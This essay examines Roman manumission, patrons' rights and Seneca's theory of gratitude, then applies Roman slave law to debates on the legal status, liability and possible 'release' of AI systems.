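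Strangely, Seneca claims that no nation except Macedonia had ever allowed a lawsuit for ingratitude (3.6). His claim gives some support to Sargenti's late date for the charge against ungrateful freedmen, but the senate debate of AD 56 shows that patrons could already have a bad freedman banished. Seneca must have known of that debate, and may have been one of the advisers Nero consulted, though Tacitus does not name them. He was probably thinking of a general lawsuit between citizens, and either forgot the freedmen or left out an awkward exception.

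The one exception he discusses is parents, who had legal authority over their children (3.11). He says that society needs people to raise children and that parents cannot choose the child they get, so they deserve some power in return for the risk. Other benefactors can choose whom to help, so they must blame themselves if they choose badly.

A patron chose which slave to free, often after watching him for years, so by Seneca's reasoning he should have had no more help from the courts than anyone else whose kindness went unreturned. The opponents of re-enslavement in AD 56 said something similar when they told owners to think carefully before granting freedom.

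### What a slave can give a master

Before manumission, a master might be indebted to his slave. The Stoic Hecaton asked whether a slave could confer a benefit on his master. Some philosophers distinguished benefits, which come from strangers, from the duties of relatives and the services of slaves. They held that a slave's work gave him no claim on anyone, because he could not refuse to do it.

Seneca replies in three steps (3.18–22):

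1. The giver's intention makes something a benefit, and a slave can be just, brave and generous, so he can have the right intention.
2. If obedience to a superior ruled out benefits, subjects could not benefit kings, nor soldiers their generals. Everyone agrees that they can.
3. A master cannot command everything. Whatever a slave does beyond his orders, out of affection, is a benefit, because he could have left it undone.

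The same rule applies to the master. He has to provide food and clothing, so these don't count as benefits, but teaching a slave the arts that free men learn does.

*On Benefits* then tells a series of stories. During the siege of Grumentum, in southern Italy, two slaves deserted to the attackers. When the town fell, they ran to their old house and marched their mistress out, telling everyone that she had been cruel and that they were taking her to be punished. They hid her until the killing stopped, and she immediately freed them both (3.23). In another story, a senator called Rufus said over dinner that he hoped Augustus would not return safely from a journey. The next morning his slave told him what he had said while drunk and urged him to confess before anyone informed on him. Augustus forgave Rufus and gave him a large sum of money. Rufus freed the slave, though Seneca remarks that Augustus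 had already paid for the man's freedom (3.27).

Seneca does not raise the problem these stories create for the patron. The two slaves at Grumentum had saved their mistress's life, which he ranks above liberty. By freeing them she was returning a favour, and arguably not in full. Yet in law she would have become their patron, and they would have owed her respect for the rest of their lives.

Seneca's argument is less useful to a slave who never had the chance to do something heroic. Twenty years of ploughing count only as service, because the master ordered it. Seneca supports this with a definition from Chrysippus, an earlier head of the Stoic school, who called a slave "a hireling for life". But a hireling agrees to the job and gets paid. If the comparison held, the master would owe wages for those twenty years, and that debt would come before anything the slave owed for his freedom.

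Seneca is also too quick to say that slavery affects only the body and leaves the mind free (3.20). This lets him credit slaves with virtue, but it understates the harm slavery did.

### How children can outdo their parents

Seneca says he has defended the slave's power to give benefits so that he can claim the same for sons (3.29). He asks whether a child can ever give a parent more than he received. His opponent says no, because the child would have nothing to give if his parents had not given him life, so whatever he does for them is their own benefit coming back.

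A patron could say exactly the same about freedom. Everything a freedman built up after his release depended on it, and the patron's share of the estate gave this claim a legal form. Seneca does not mention freedmen here, but his replies largely apply to them:

- A thing can outgrow its origin. The Rhine is small at its source, and a tree is much larger than its roots, though it could not stand without them (3.29).
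- The opponent's rule leads back forever. If a son owes everything to whoever made his life possible, he owes still more to ancestors he has never heard of, and to the doctor who once cured his father (3.29–30).
- Bare life is a small gift. Flies and worms have it too. What matters is living well, and a son who has studied and behaved honourably has done much of that himself (3.30–31).
- Parents have a child partly for pleasure, or for the rewards the state gives to fathers, and they do not know whom they are giving life to. A son who rescues his father knows exactly whom he is helping (3.31–33).
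- Help is worth more to someone who needs it. A living man needs his life, while an unborn child needs nothing. A son who saves his father's life twice has therefore given more than he got (3.35).

The argument that leads back to the ancestors is good because it shows that being necessary for someone's later success does not entitle a person to credit for all of it. The last argument is much weaker. Seneca counts rescues as if each were worth the same, although he has just told judges that nobody can weigh one benefit against another. He also compares a father in danger with a child who does not yet exist, and it is doubtful whether life can be a benefit of any size to someone who does not exist.

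A more serious problem is that Seneca argues mainly against a claim based on birth. Parents also feed and teach their children for years, and elsewhere he values that upbringing above every other benefit. He says that a son may repay food with food and give more pleasure by it (3.32), but this hardly answers the objection.

Of Seneca's arguments about children, the one about living well applies best to freedmen, because a patron gave a freedman the chance to trade for himself but the freedman did the trading. The argument from need favours the patron. A slave, unlike an unborn child, already existed, wanted freedom badly and understood what he was getting, so by that test release was a greater gift than birth. Seneca still wanted children to obey. His ideal son submits to his parents even when they are harsh, and refuses only to let them outdo him in kindness (3.38).

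Seneca denied that fathers win this contest just because they started first (3.36). Immanuel Kant disagreed, holding in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that nobody can fully repay a benefactor, who will always have the merit of having been kind first. Kant seems right about one kind of merit, since a first gift doesn't repay an earlier one. But the mistress at Grumentum could not have claimed that merit, because her slaves had acted before she did.

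Jane English argues in "What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?" (1979) that favours between near-strangers create debts but love and friendship do not. Grown children should help their parents because they care for them, and the duty ends if the friendship does. She would agree with Seneca that ingratitude is not a matter for lawsuits, but would reject his contest over whether children can give more than they received. If she is right, a freedman who stayed fond of his patron had reasons to help him, but manumission alone gave none to a freedman who had always hated his.

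### Three releases under Seneca's tests

A master who freed a clerk without payment, out of fondness, came closest to giving a real benefit, and Roman law gave such a patron the most rights. Seneca takes nearly the opposite view, saying that benefits should be gifts and not investments, and that a man who thinks of repayment when he gives deserves disappointment (1.1). By that standard, a master who made the clerk swear to a hundred days' work before freeing him was making a loan.

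Seneca also judges a gift by its timing, saying that someone who gives late has been unwilling for a long time (1.1). By this standard, freeing a slave in a will looks rather ungenerous, because the master kept the slave for as long as he could use him.

Suppose that the clerk pays the market price. Seneca gives the example of a man who buys grain: he would starve without it, but he does not owe the merchant his life, because he paid (6.14). Even if the grain, or the freedom, is worth far more than it cost, Seneca holds that the buyer owes nothing more, because the two sides agreed on the price. He makes an exception for a doctor who sits up all night with a patient, or a teacher who takes special trouble with a pupil, because they have given something personal that the fee did not cover (6.16). A master who had taught the clerk his profession might have a similar claim to thanks. The jurist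 Marcellus did not require any such extra service, and let the heir of a master who had taken money accuse the freedman of ingratitude.

In the third case the master frees the clerk for his own profit, perhaps to buy a younger man with the money or to have a business agent who can sue. Seneca asks whether the master was thinking of the clerk at all (6.12–13). A dealer who fattens his captives to sell them does them no favour. But a giver can still do someone a favour when he profits too, even if he profits more than the recipient, provided he meant to benefit both.

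Seneca gives the example of a candidate who must ransom ten prisoners to win office. If there are many prisoners, each one he picks owes him something for being chosen. If he picks them by lot, they owe him only a little, for being included in the draw. If there are only ten prisoners, they owe him nothing, since he had to ransom them all.

The *lex Fufia Caninia* limited how many slaves an owner could free by will, so many testators had to choose whom to free, and the slaves they named could thank them for that choice. But the owner's motive might still spoil the gift. Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek historian who lived in Rome under Augustus, complained of men who freed all their slaves at death so that a crowd in freedmen's caps would follow the funeral. Seneca says of a similar giver that he made his offering to his own pride (1.7).

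Koops explains the patron's legal rights mainly by the patron's sacrifice, which these tests do not measure. Seneca thinks it stingy to say that an act is a benefit only if the giver loses something by it (6.13). His standard is fairer to a kind master who loses nothing, but a court could hardly use it, because anyone can claim to have meant well.

### Whether a master had freedom to give

The sociologist Orlando Patterson, in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), describes manumission as an exchange of gifts. The slave's money already belonged to his master, so Patterson treats the payment for freedom as a token. He sees the release as the master's gift, which the freedman repaid with later loyalty and service. The freedman was no longer a slave, but the exchange made him dependent in a new way.

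Patterson's account of freedom as a gift explains why a patron who had taken a full price could still expect respect and part of the estate. But the jurists treated the slave's money as a genuine payment when they denied such a patron labour, and when they left a nominal buyer with almost no claims. Patterson's account also describes how the bond worked, and a freedman might behave as if he had received a gift without really owing anything for it. The idea of a gift was useful to owners too. Mouritsen cites Wiedemann's suggestion that freeing slaves eased owners' consciences.

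Epictetus, a Stoic teacher born around AD 55, doubted that a master could make a slave free. PhilPapers records that he was a slave of Epaphroditus, one of Nero's ministers, and later gained his freedom. In his *Discourses* (4.1) he defines a free person as one who lives as he wishes and cannot be compelled. He imagines a slave who longs for release and expects to be happy as soon as he gets it. Once free, the man has no dinner and must flatter someone to get one. He falls in love, suffers, and misses the days when somebody else fed and clothed him. Then he decides that he needs a gold ring, and finally a seat in the senate, which Epictetus calls the finest slavery of all.

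If Epictetus is right, a patron gave his freedman a legal status but demanded duties in return as if he had given something far more valuable. But the argument also weakens any complaint against the master, because if legal freedom matters so little, he took little by withholding it. Seneca has the same difficulty. As a Stoic, he says that the things people give are neither good nor bad in themselves (1.6), yet he thinks life without liberty is worse than death. The second view is more convincing when applied to a slave, whose owner could flog him.

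### Whether ending a wrong is a gift

The main objection to the Roman premise starts from the jurists' own view that slavery was *contra naturam*, against nature. *Tekst & Uitleg*, a Dutch guide to Florentinus's text (D. 1.5.4), also prints his definition of liberty as the natural ability to do what one likes unless force or law prevents it. In *The Digest of Justinian* (1904), Ulpian adds that at first everyone was born free and slavery was unknown, so manumission was unknown too (D. 1.1.4). Once slavery arrived, manumission followed as a "relief", which in the Latin is again *beneficium*.

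Ulpian calls it a benefit to give people back what they had by nature. An obvious objection is Seneca's remark that "to end an injury is not a benefit" (6.26). He says there is no merit in lifting a burden that one has imposed oneself, or in imprisoning a man in order to release him. Seneca was criticising people so anxious to repay a favour that they pray for their benefactor to get into trouble, not writing about slavery. But the principle is general, and he gives no reason to exempt masters from it.

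Seneca comes closer to slavery when he discusses Brutus, whose life Julius Caesar spared after defeating him in a civil war. Seneca denies that Brutus owed Caesar a son's devotion, because a man who only refrains from killing has not given life (2.20). Florentinus derives *servi* (slaves) from *servare* (to save), since generals sold their captives instead of killing them. If Seneca is right about Brutus, a captive also owed his captor nothing for sparing his life.

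A defender of the patron could answer that slavery was lawful, so the master had done no injury. Florentinus and Ulpian would probably have said this, since they called slavery unnatural without calling it a crime. But this answer makes the freedman's debt depend on the law that had put him in the master's power. A moral debt needs a better basis, and Seneca thought a master could wrong his slave (3.22).

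The second answer is better. Most owners had bought or inherited people whom others had enslaved, and nothing obliged them to let those people go. An owner who did so voluntarily gave up a valuable worker. That is roughly what A. John Simmons requires for a debt of gratitude in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), where the benefactor must make a voluntary effort or sacrifice that provides something the recipient wants. The freedman might also gain more than he had lost. A Syrian captive who became a Roman citizen gained a status he had not had before his capture, so his master had done more than undo the harm.

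This reply justifies some gratitude in some cases. It hardly applies to Junian Latins, who did not receive citizenship, or to a kidnapped Roman, who only recovered what was his. It also overstates the owner's sacrifice if he had no moral right to the worker he gave up. Someone who buys a captive and keeps him for twenty years is responsible for those twenty years, whoever captured him. Seneca lets the recipient weigh benefits against injuries and decide whether anything is still owed (6.4–6), and a freedman who did so honestly might well conclude that his patron owed him.

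An owner who bought a captive with his own money and freed him the same week has the strongest claim to thanks, because he paid to remove a burden he had done little to impose. Roman law gave this owner the same rights as one who freed a slave without payment after twenty years of work.

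## Roman slave law in the debate on AI systems

Lawyers who write about AI have turned to Roman slave law mainly to decide who should pay when software makes a bad bargain. An AI agent, a program that acts for its user with little supervision, can commit the user to a purchase or cause a loss. But the law treats the agent as a thing, so it cannot owe money. Roman creditors had a similar problem with slaves who ran shops, until the praetor allowed them to sue the slaves' owners.

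### The peculium as a fund for software

Andrew Katz, a technology lawyer, proposed a modern peculium in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), an article for the Society for Computers and Law. An owner could register a software agent and set aside a fund for it, and the owner's liability would be limited to the amount in the fund. An owner who did not register would probably be liable for everything the agent did. The register would show who owned the agent, how large its fund was, and how much of the fund might still be needed to cover earlier deals. An insurer or similar institution would back the fund. It would at first require a deposit of the full amount, but once it could judge the risk, it would back part of the fund for an annual fee instead.

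Suppose an agent has a fund of 10,000 euros and has already risked 7,000 on other contracts. A seller who checks the register sees that only 3,000 is free and can refuse a larger order. A Roman creditor had no such register, and Katz asks how anyone dealing with a slave knew the size of the peculium, and what stopped the master from taking it back before judgment. His scheme therefore improves on the Roman one, and he would also remove the limit on liability for fraud and for dangerous goods that killed or injured someone.

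The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has also considered a digital peculium. In *Apples, oranges, robots*, he writes that a 2017 European Parliament resolution revived the debate on the legal status of robots and made it ideological. The resolution suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. A digital peculium would not require legal personality, since the Roman peculium worked for slaves who had none. Floridi and Taddeo (2018), in *Romans would have denied robots legal personhood*, use the Roman precedent to argue against electronic persons, as their title shows.

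Heine and Quintavalla point out that the peculium was only one of several Roman remedies, and they want AI law to be equally varied. They distinguish three risks and suggest a Roman approach to each:

- An AI system may act on its own. Its owner could be liable for the tasks he gave it, as a Roman was for the business he entrusted to a manager, while its producer or programmer might answer for the rest.
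- A person and an AI system may work so closely that nobody can tell which of them made a mistake, as when a surgeon operates with a robot. An owner who profits from the joint work could have to pay anyway.
- Several systems may learn from one another to keep prices high. The court could identify the owners who had profited and pay the victims from a common pool.

The suggestion about prices matches Roman law least closely. It draws on the *actio tributoria*, which made a master who knew about his slave's trade share the trading stock equally with the other creditors. That action divided one slave's stock and did not collect profits from several owners. The general point still holds, because a single rule for every AI system would be cruder than the rules the praetors had.

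Deibel (2021), in *Back to (for) the Future*, focuses on the slave's double classification as person and thing. She argues that Roman jurists could give slaves a role in commerce while keeping them under an owner's power, and that lawmakers might do something similar for AI without deciding whether it resembles a human being. She doubts that the peculium can simply be copied, and asks whether an AI system would be competent to manage a fund. *Artificial intelligence in ancient Rome* (2023) asks whether AI will create a new type of slavery.

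### Whether the borrowing includes manumission

Most proposals that borrow from Roman slave law leave out manumission. Katz mentions that slaves often bought their freedom with the peculium, but says that software agents cannot be freed, punished or given incentives in the foreseeable future. In his scheme, all the agent's income belongs to its owner. He therefore borrows the limit on liability but not the slave's incentive to save for freedom. Koops considers that incentive a main reason for the peculium.

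Deibel suggests that if the law ever gives AI legal capacity, an AI system could be a "quasi-libertinus", roughly a quasi-freedman, with a patron. The patron might be its operator, manufacturer, data trainer or designer, depending on the relationship. She reasons that nobody can separate the technology from the people involved in making it.

Deibel's tie between maker and system is an unusual basis for patronage. A Roman became a patron by freeing a slave, not by making or training one, and a doctor who taught another man's slave medicine gained no claim on that slave. The tie looks more like the one between parent and child. It also leaves open which of the four candidates would have the patron's rights. Roman law allowed a freedman to have several patrons, but they had usually owned him together, so their shares were clear.

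### The objections

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, says that discarded slave laws are "not the strongest case" for a new legal structure, particularly since legislators can already create companies with limited liability. He also calls the analogy between emancipation and the recognition of machines "powerful but perilous", because equating AI with oppressed people risks trivialising what the struggle for human rights achieved.

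Writers usually answer the first objection by saying that nobody wants to revive slavery. Deibel states that her comparison does not defend it, and Heine and Quintavalla deny that Roman law offers a blueprint. This reply answers the moral charge better than the practical one. If company law already does what the peculium did, the Roman example is a useful illustration but adds little to the case for reform. The second objection is stronger against writers who draw on manumission than against those who only want to know who pays a software agent's debts.

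A more practical objection is that an AI system may be unable to pay damages. If a self-driving car were a legal person, Chesterman says, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, raise the same problem but note that compulsory insurance could reduce it. Katz's fund would also reduce it, but anyone whose loss exceeded the fund would bear the difference, so the size of the fund matters more than whether the system is a person.

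Alexander and colleagues also ask who the legal person would be. A developer can copy, retrain or merge an AI system. If a company runs a thousand copies and one of them breaks a contract, it is unclear whether the other 999 are liable. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Bryson (2026) rejects legal personality for anything that people can manufacture and quickly replicate, and says no artefact can be a human's peer.

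Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, reply to such objections by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that society can split up. A system might be open to lawsuits without having a vote, even if no one has settled whether it is conscious. It would need a stable address, such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity. Their main example is a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software, as courts arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach.

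Alexander and colleagues read the law on ships differently. In their view, a court that arrests a ship is asserting power over the property of someone absent or unknown, not treating the ship as a person. If they are right, a court could seize an ownerless system's money without making the system a person. Registration would help trace copies, but it would not settle whether a retrained system still owed its old debts.

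### What it means to release an AI system

When a company releases an AI system on the market, it usually lets customers use the system but remains its owner, which is closer to hiring out a slave than to freeing one.

A company may publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download and run a copy, and the company loses most of its control over what people do with it. But the copy gains no rights, and each person who downloads one becomes another master, who decides what work it does and when to delete it.

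For an AI system, only a grant of legal independence would resemble manumission. The system would have to be able to own money, make contracts and answer for its debts in its own name. Losing its owner would not be enough because, as Deibel notes, a Roman slave without an owner was still a slave, though Claudius made an exception for abandoned sick slaves. The system that outlives its owner in Leibo and colleagues' example is more like an ownerless slave than a freedman.

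No developer can currently grant an AI system legal personhood. Alexander and colleagues found that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter. Utah passed a law in 2024 that denies robots personhood, Idaho's code has a similar section, and legislators in Ohio have proposed one in House Bill 469. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but Chesterman dismisses this as a publicity stunt. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes AI under current law as "mere property", with no rights, duties or direct liability.

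Under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and similar laws, software, including an AI system, can make a valid contract for its user. But *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that an AI agent is not an agent in the common-law sense, meaning someone who owes duties to the person they act for. A freedman who managed his patron's shop could owe such duties and be sued for neglecting them.

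Recent proposals mostly tie AI systems more closely to people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would link each AI agent to an identified legal person, whose name could stay confidential, and check each governed action against the agent's legal authority before the action took effect. Chesterman lists several options for the future, including a ban on self-aware machines and a limited status that would let a system act for people but never in its own name. He thinks states should not grant AI personality today, but would leave the question open in case a system one day shows sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability. Alexander and colleagues also oppose personhood for current systems, but expect it to become the more coherent choice for some future systems.

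Some developers have said what they may owe their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but did not promise to act on those preferences. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude cannot quit as a human can and is not paid. The models, which Anthropic still owns, cannot enforce these self-imposed commitments.

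### The freedman's duties applied to a released system

The following hypothetical comparison goes beyond what these writers argue. Suppose a new statute lets a company free a translation system, which can then keep its earnings. The system earns 10,000 euros a month and pays 6,000 for the computers it runs on.

The company might demand half of the system's working time in return for its release. The system would then earn 5,000 euros a month for itself but still owe 6,000 for computing, so it would soon have to shut down. If the company paid for the computing used in its half of the time, the system would owe only 3,000 and could survive. Roman jurists disputed a similar question, who should feed a freedman on the days he worked for his patron. Their practice of measuring labour in days would not suit an AI system, because a hundred copies could complete a hundred days' work by tomorrow.

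A Roman slave's oath did not bind him until he repeated it as a free man. A company could train its AI system to agree to the terms before releasing it, so even a promise made after release would be poor evidence that the system had accepted them freely.

Freedmen could not testify against their patrons. A similar rule for AI would be harmful, because a released system might be the best witness to its former owner's misconduct. Commodus also let patrons take back control of ungrateful freedmen. A similar power over AI would be easier to justify, since a released system might prove dangerous. But the justification would be public safety, not ingratitude, so the power should belong to a regulator rather than a former owner, who might use it to get rid of a competitor.

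The patron's most valuable claim usually fell due when the freedman died. An AI system need not die, so a company that freed one might never collect. If the company could claim the system's money at shutdown, it would have a reason to shut the system down. Under the *lex Papia Poppaea*, three natural children defeated a patron's claim. If copies counted as children, a system could defeat the company's claim within minutes by making three copies of itself.

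The company could instead take payment for the release in instalments. If it valued the system at 48,000 euros, the monthly surplus of 4,000 would cover the price in a year. This is the most workable of the Roman arrangements, but a patron who accepted payment could not also demand labour.

A patron who refused to feed a poor freedman lost his claims to the freedman's labour and estate. Similarly, a company that refused to provide computing or repairs for a system it had freed would lose its claims on that system. This might persuade a company to maintain a profitable system, but not an obsolete one with no earnings to claim. The Roman rule had the same weakness when a freedman could not work and had no estate to leave. Anthropic's promise to keep old weights at least covers models that no longer earn anything, although storing a model provides much less support than running it.

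Under Roman law, a freedman became liable for thefts he had committed as a slave. This is the worst rule to borrow for AI systems. If the translation system had leaked a client's secrets and caused a loss of 200,000 euros, the company could free it before the client sued. The client would then have a claim against the system, which has a surplus of 4,000 euros a month and would need more than four years to pay, even if nobody else had a claim on it. The company should remain liable for harm before the release and for later harm caused by its own design. A better model is the Roman rule on a manager's contracts, which left the owner liable after the manager's release.

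### Where the comparison breaks down

Roman slaves were wronged human beings with lives of their own. A captive might have had a home, a language and a family before anyone owned him, and could want them back. An AI system has no earlier freedom for its maker to return. Heine and Quintavalla accept that slaves had human capacities that AI lacks, but think this matters little in deciding who should bear a business loss. The difference is very important for manumission, which changed a person's life as well as his creditors' rights.

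Scholars disagree about whether an AI system can have interests. Chesterman sees no evidence of consciousness in any existing system, while Alexander and colleagues mention research suggesting that some systems, possibly including current ones, may have mental states and even be able to suffer. Either way, the maker has little claim to a system's gratitude for releasing it. Release does not benefit a system that has no interests. If the system does have interests, its maker may have owed it decent treatment all along, and might have had no right to own it.

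Alexander and colleagues distinguish persons the law creates, such as companies, from persons it recognises because of what they already are, such as human beings. Roman law had a similar distinction between manumission, which gave a slave a new status, and a verdict of free birth, which recognised that someone held as a slave had been free all along. If an AI system ever deserved personhood because of its nature, the verdict of free birth would be the closer precedent, and the system's maker could not claim a patron's rights.

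Copying also weakens the maker's claim to a patron's rights. Koops explains many of those rights by what the patron had sacrificed. When Silvanus's will freed Cronion, Silvanus's heir lost a slave. A company could free one copy of a system and keep an identical one at work, so it might give up almost nothing, and on Koops's principle it would deserve very few rights over the freed copy.

A company could train a system to be grateful. Roman masters also tried to shape their slaves' feelings, but they could not determine what a freedman would feel. Seneca thought gratitude earned no credit unless a person was free to be ungrateful. If a company trained a system to thank it, the thanks would show that the training had worked, but would give no independent reason to think the system owed the company anything.
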